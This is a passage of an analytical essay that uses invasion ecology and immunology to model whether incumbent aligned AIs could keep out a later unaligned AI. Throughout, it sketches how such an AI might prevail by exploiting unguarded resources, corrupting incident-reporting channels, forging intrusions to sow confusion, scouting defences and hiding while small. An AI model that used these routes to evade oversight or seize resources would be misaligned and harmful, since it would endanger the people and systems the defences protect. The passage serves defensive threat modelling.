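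dN2/dt = r2·N2·(1 − (N2 + a21·N1)/K2)

and the residents follow the same equation with the labels 1 and 2 exchanged. When the first few invaders arrive, the residents have already grown to K1, and N2 is close to zero. The equation becomes

dN2/dt ≈ r2·N2·(1 − a21·K1/K2)

This is positive only if K2 > a21·K1, so a rare invader spreads only if that condition holds.

Suppose K1 is 100 and K2 is 150. The invaders are the better competitors in that the same place supports 50% more of them. If a21 is 1.6, they still die out, because K2 would have to exceed 160 for them to spread. If a21 is 1.4, K2 has to exceed only 140, so they spread. The outcome then depends on a12, the harm an invader does to the residents. If a12 is 1, the residents disappear. If it is 0.5, the two species coexist at about 83 residents and 33 invaders.

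The invaders' growth speed, r2, isn't part of the rule. It multiplies the whole expression, so a higher r2 makes a growing population grow faster and a shrinking one shrink faster. Growth speed is decisive in the formula for the time to parity because that formula lets both sides grow without limit, whereas in the competition model the residents have already filled the space. While companies keep adding data centres, a newcomer can compete for the new ones, so the parity formula is probably the better guide. The competition model fits when growth has slowed and the incumbents already use nearly everything.

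Growth speed matters again if the invaders suffer steady losses. In *Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition*, Bakkeren, Piskovsky and colleagues (2025) built a more general model of bacteria. In it, a rare strain gets in only if its initial growth rate exceeds its rate of loss. In the example where a21 is 1.4, the invaders initially grow at r2·(1 − 140/150), or r2/15. If r2 is 1 per month, that is about 7% a month, so incumbents that found and shut down 10% of the invaders' copies every month would eliminate them. If r2 is 2 per month, the invaders would grow at about 13% a month and survive.

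The rule also covers only rare invaders. Suppose a21 is 1.6, a12 is 1, and both species multiply at the same speed r. The invaders' growth rate minus the residents' is then r·(5·N2 − N1)/1500, so the invaders' share grows only if they start with more than a fifth of the residents' numbers. Fifteen invaders among 100 residents die out, while 25 take over. A newcomer with 1% of the world's computing power would be far below such a threshold, but a newcomer that captured a third of the incumbents' systems through a shared flaw would be well above it.

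### How well residents keep invaders out

Outside the model, residents seldom exclude invaders completely. *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (Levine, Adler and Yelenik, 2004) combined the results of earlier studies of foreign plants. Residents made it significantly harder for individual invaders to establish themselves, but there was little evidence that they repelled invasions altogether. They mostly limited how common the invaders became.

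Holding a newcomer to a few thousand hidden computers would stop it from ruling the world, but not necessarily from releasing a disease.

Adler and his colleagues also found that plant-eating animals reduced the invaders' success as much as competing plants did. The nearest equivalent for the incumbents is a security service that hunts newcomers down, and the comparison suggests it could matter as much as owning most of the resources. Parker, Burkepile and Hay (2006), in *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions*, looked at 63 field experiments with more than 100 foreign plant species. Native plant-eating animals suppressed the foreign plants, while foreign animals helped them. Parker and his colleagues proposed that this happens because plants are especially vulnerable to animals they never evolved to resist.

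Unfamiliarity can therefore hurt an invader as well as the residents. A later unaligned AI would probably suffer less from it than a foreign plant does, because it could read about the incumbent AIs, and perhaps practise against a copy of one, before doing anything noticeable.

The size of the area also matters. In small experiments, places with more native species tend to have fewer foreign ones, but in surveys of large regions they often have more. *Scale dependent effects of biotic resistance to biological invasion* (Byers and Noonburg, 2003) explains this difference with a model in which the number of available resources varies between communities. A region with many kinds of soil and shelter has room for many native species and many invaders. Similarly, a test of one well-guarded network may be a poor guide to how well a whole country, with thousands of different systems, would keep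 an intruder out.

### Starving an invader

The best evidence from controlled experiments comes from gut bacteria. *Microbiome diversity protects against pathogens by nutrient blocking* (Spragge, Bakkeren et al., 2023) tested 100 strains of human gut bacteria against two pathogens, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Salmonella*. It then tested ten of the best strains under harder conditions, one at a time. Most provided no noticeable protection, and even with the best of them, a strain of *E. coli*, the pathogens reached at least 100 million cells per millilitre. All ten together cut *Klebsiella* numbers more than a thousandfold and *Salmonella* about a hundredfold. Ten of the worst performers together did little or nothing.

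Diversity helped because different species eat different things. A community protected well only if its species could together use enough of the nutrients that the pathogen used, and two communities with the same overlap did about equally well even if one had more species. To test this, the researchers added a sugar alcohol called galactitol. Both pathogens could eat it, but *E. coli* was the only one of the ten residents that could. When they replaced the *E. coli* with a mutant that couldn't absorb galactitol, the protection disappeared. It came back when they disabled the same ability in *Salmonella*.

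So a single resource that nobody else was using was enough to defeat the defence. For the incumbents, the equivalent of galactitol might be idle university computers, or a payment service that doesn't check its customers' identities. Controlling 99% of resources wouldn't help much if the remaining 1% were unguarded and big enough for the newcomer's purposes. But using a resource protects it less well in computing than in the gut. Once a bacterium has eaten a sugar molecule, no other can have it, whereas a hacker can take over a data centre that is already busy.

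The same pattern held in mice raised without any bacteria of their own, although they needed more resident species for good protection. The mice were given a harmless variant of *Salmonella*, and no community in the experiments had more than 50 species, while natural guts contain hundreds.

Bakkeren and colleagues tested what an invading bacterial strain needs to replace a resident one. They let one strain of *E. coli* grow for eight hours and then added another. In some trials the second strain made colicin, a protein that kills related bacteria. In some, it could eat sorbitol, a sugar alcohol in the growth medium, while the resident could not. Without exclusive access to sorbitol, the invader failed whether or not it made colicin. With exclusive access but no colicin, it lived alongside the resident. It displaced the resident only when it had both.

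The colicin did nothing at first because a handful of cells make too little of it. A newcomer with few computers would have the same problem if it tried to wear the incumbents down with drones or repeated small hacks. The result is much less reassuring about a weapon that copies itself, such as a virus, or a forged warning that sets off somebody else's missiles, because the damage these do doesn't depend on the number of attackers.

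Resident bacteria also protect their host only while they are alive. *Role of the gut microbiota in nutrient competition* (Horrocks, King and colleagues, 2023) describes how antibiotics kill resident bacteria and leave their nutrients to pathogens, including ones the antibiotic can't kill. If governments responded to a frightening incident by shutting down all the aligned AI, they might create the same kind of opening for unaligned AI, unless they also switched off or guarded the computers the aligned AI had been running on.

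Being first helps harmful microbes as much as harmless ones. Probiotics, live bacteria meant to improve people's health, often fail to settle. *Why probiotics fail* attributes this to resident microbes having already used up what a new arrival needs, which also keeps many pathogens out. If the first widely used AI systems turned out to be unaligned, a well-aligned one released later would be in the same position as the probiotic.

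### Founding numbers and repeated introductions

Propagule pressure is the number of individuals that people release into a new place, whether all at once or over many attempts. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) analysed 56 studies of it and found that species were consistently more likely to establish themselves when more individuals were released. It found no evidence that repeated introductions had a stronger or weaker effect than larger ones. In the 11 experiments with the most detailed data, ten times as many founders raised the odds of success about 11-fold, which would take a group's chance from 10% to about 55%. The number of founders mattered most between 10 and 100, and the paper concluded that only keeping a species out entirely guarantees that it won't establish itself.

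With ten or fewer founders, the relationship between group size and success is doubtful. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* covers 227 releases of two to ten birds. Pairs succeeded in 18 of 67 releases (27%) and groups of ten in 4 of 17 (24%), with no significant trend between those sizes. This is compatible with the steep rise in success between 10 and 100 founders, but it also means that very small groups are less harmless than one might hope.

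The benefit of more arrivals levels off at high numbers. In the simulated plant community of *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, raising the number of arriving individuals to 100 a year did not increase the number of successful invasions. In the model, invasions with few arrivals fail because small populations grow too slowly to withstand competition and harsh conditions.

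Part of this doesn't apply to AI. Two birds may fail to establish a population because both are male or a storm kills them, but a single copy of an AI can start a population by itself and store backups in several countries. An AI newcomer is probably still most vulnerable while it is small.

Australia's rabbits show how misleading a run of failures can be. At least 90 introductions of rabbits between 1788 and 1859 did not lead to an invasion. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported about two dozen from England, and their descendants overran the continent. A genetic study in 2022 traced the invasion mainly to that shipment and suggested that it succeeded because of the rabbits' wild ancestry, since earlier arrivals had been largely domestic. A later unaligned AI with an ability that none of its predecessors had could likewise surprise the aligned AIs already in place.

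### Immune memory

The immune system is a closer match for the incumbents than a meadow is, because it detects and attacks intruders. When a virus infects someone for the first time, only a few of their immune cells recognise it, and these take a week or more to multiply. Some of the new cells survive for years as memory cells, so the response to a second infection with the same virus takes only a few days. A virus that doubled every eight hours would multiply about a billionfold in ten days, but only 512-fold in three.

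Immune memory can last a lifetime. In 1846 measles reached the Faroe Islands, which had had no cases since 1781, and about 6,000 of the 7,800 inhabitants caught it. The Danish doctor Peter Panum, who went to investigate, found that none of the old people who had had measles in 1781 caught it again.

Incumbents could have a better memory of attacks than a body does because they could share it. People can't pass their memory cells to each other, but one hospital's AI could send a description of an attack to every other hospital within minutes. The incumbents could also imitate vaccination, which gives a body the memory without the disease, by attacking their own systems and learning from what gets through.

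### Three ways to defeat an immune system

Immune memory does not help against a pathogen that no host has encountered. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, which had no resistance to it. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because mosquitoes spread the virus and had more time to bite infected rabbits that lived longer. The surviving rabbits also bred more resistant young, and the population partly recovered.

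The virus became milder only because it needed living rabbits. A fungus that infects the skin of frogs depends much less on any one species. Some species carry it without dying, so it can keep infecting a rare species until none are left. Biologists have linked it to the extinction of about 90 species, although others dispute the count. An AI that could run its own power stations would be more like the fungus, because it could keep running after killing everyone.

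Some pathogens attack the immune system itself. HIV infects helper T cells, which direct much of the immune response. These cells multiply to fight infections, including HIV, which gives the virus more cells to infect. Similarly, a later unaligned AI that had corrupted the channel through which governments report AI incidents could reach every defender who logged in to help. Measles damages immune memory. A 2019 study of 77 unvaccinated children found that the disease had eliminated between 11% and 73% of their variety of antibodies, including those against other diseases. The equivalent for the earlier aligned AIs would be losing their records of past attacks, though they can keep copies offline.

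The immune system can also do more harm than the infection. In 2020 doctors in a large British trial gave some Covid-19 patients dexamethasone, a steroid that dampens the immune response. Deaths among patients on ventilators fell from 41% to 29%, so the patients' own immune responses had apparently caused some of the deaths. The drug didn't help patients who needed no extra oxygen.

Some pathogens even benefit from the reaction. *Microbiome-mediated regulation of pathogen virulence* describes how *Salmonella* uses chemicals from an inflamed gut to gain an advantage over many resident bacteria. Another review, *The microbiota*, lists this use of inflammation among the strategies pathogens have evolved to break through the gut's defences.

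A newcomer would benefit in a similar way if it forged an intrusion to make the incumbents disconnect one another's networks, because the confusion would make the newcomer harder for investigators to find. The steroid trial suggests that the right amount of force depends on the stage of the attack. Dampening the response helped only patients who were already very ill, so a defence that is always mild could be as dangerous as one that always responds with full force.

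### Planning on both sides

A species of gut bacteria that blocks an invader does so as a side effect of feeding itself. Evolution has no foresight, so it couldn't identify in advance the nutrient that would let *Salmonella* in. Aligned AI could list everything a newcomer would need and close the gaps beforehand. Spragge and colleagues showed on a small scale how much this could help. They compared the genes of their bacteria with those of an antibiotic-resistant *E. coli* from a patient, and used the comparison to choose some five-species communities that should resist it and others that shouldn't. The *E. coli* was typically about a hundred times rarer in the communities they expected to resist it than in the others.

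But invading species don't plan either. Rabbits went where ships took them, and seeds land where the wind drops them. Many introductions presumably fail because the species ends up in the wrong place. A later unaligned AI could study many places before it moved, choose the least guarded one, and wait until the incumbents were busy with something else. The failure rates in the bird and plant studies therefore probably overestimate how often such an AI would fail.

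Invasive species, including microbes, also count against a common objection to Yudkowsky's worry about microscopic weapons. The objection is that bacteria have been fighting over the same chemistry for billions of years, so a designed microbe would find no opening that life hadn't already filled or learned to defend. But each invader found a place where it could live and the residents couldn't stop it. Invasions show that long occupation leaves openings, though not that anyone could build a microbe able to kill everyone, since most invaders rely on the same biology as the species they displace. Incumbents that had been in place for ten years while technology changed quickly would probably have left more openings than an old forest has.

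Immune systems also evolved across many bodies. A population can survive even when immunity fails many of its members, and their deaths help make later generations more resistant. Australia's rabbits survived myxoma this way after most of them died. The incumbents would have only one world to defend, so they would have to learn from small attacks, simulations and newcomers they caught early.
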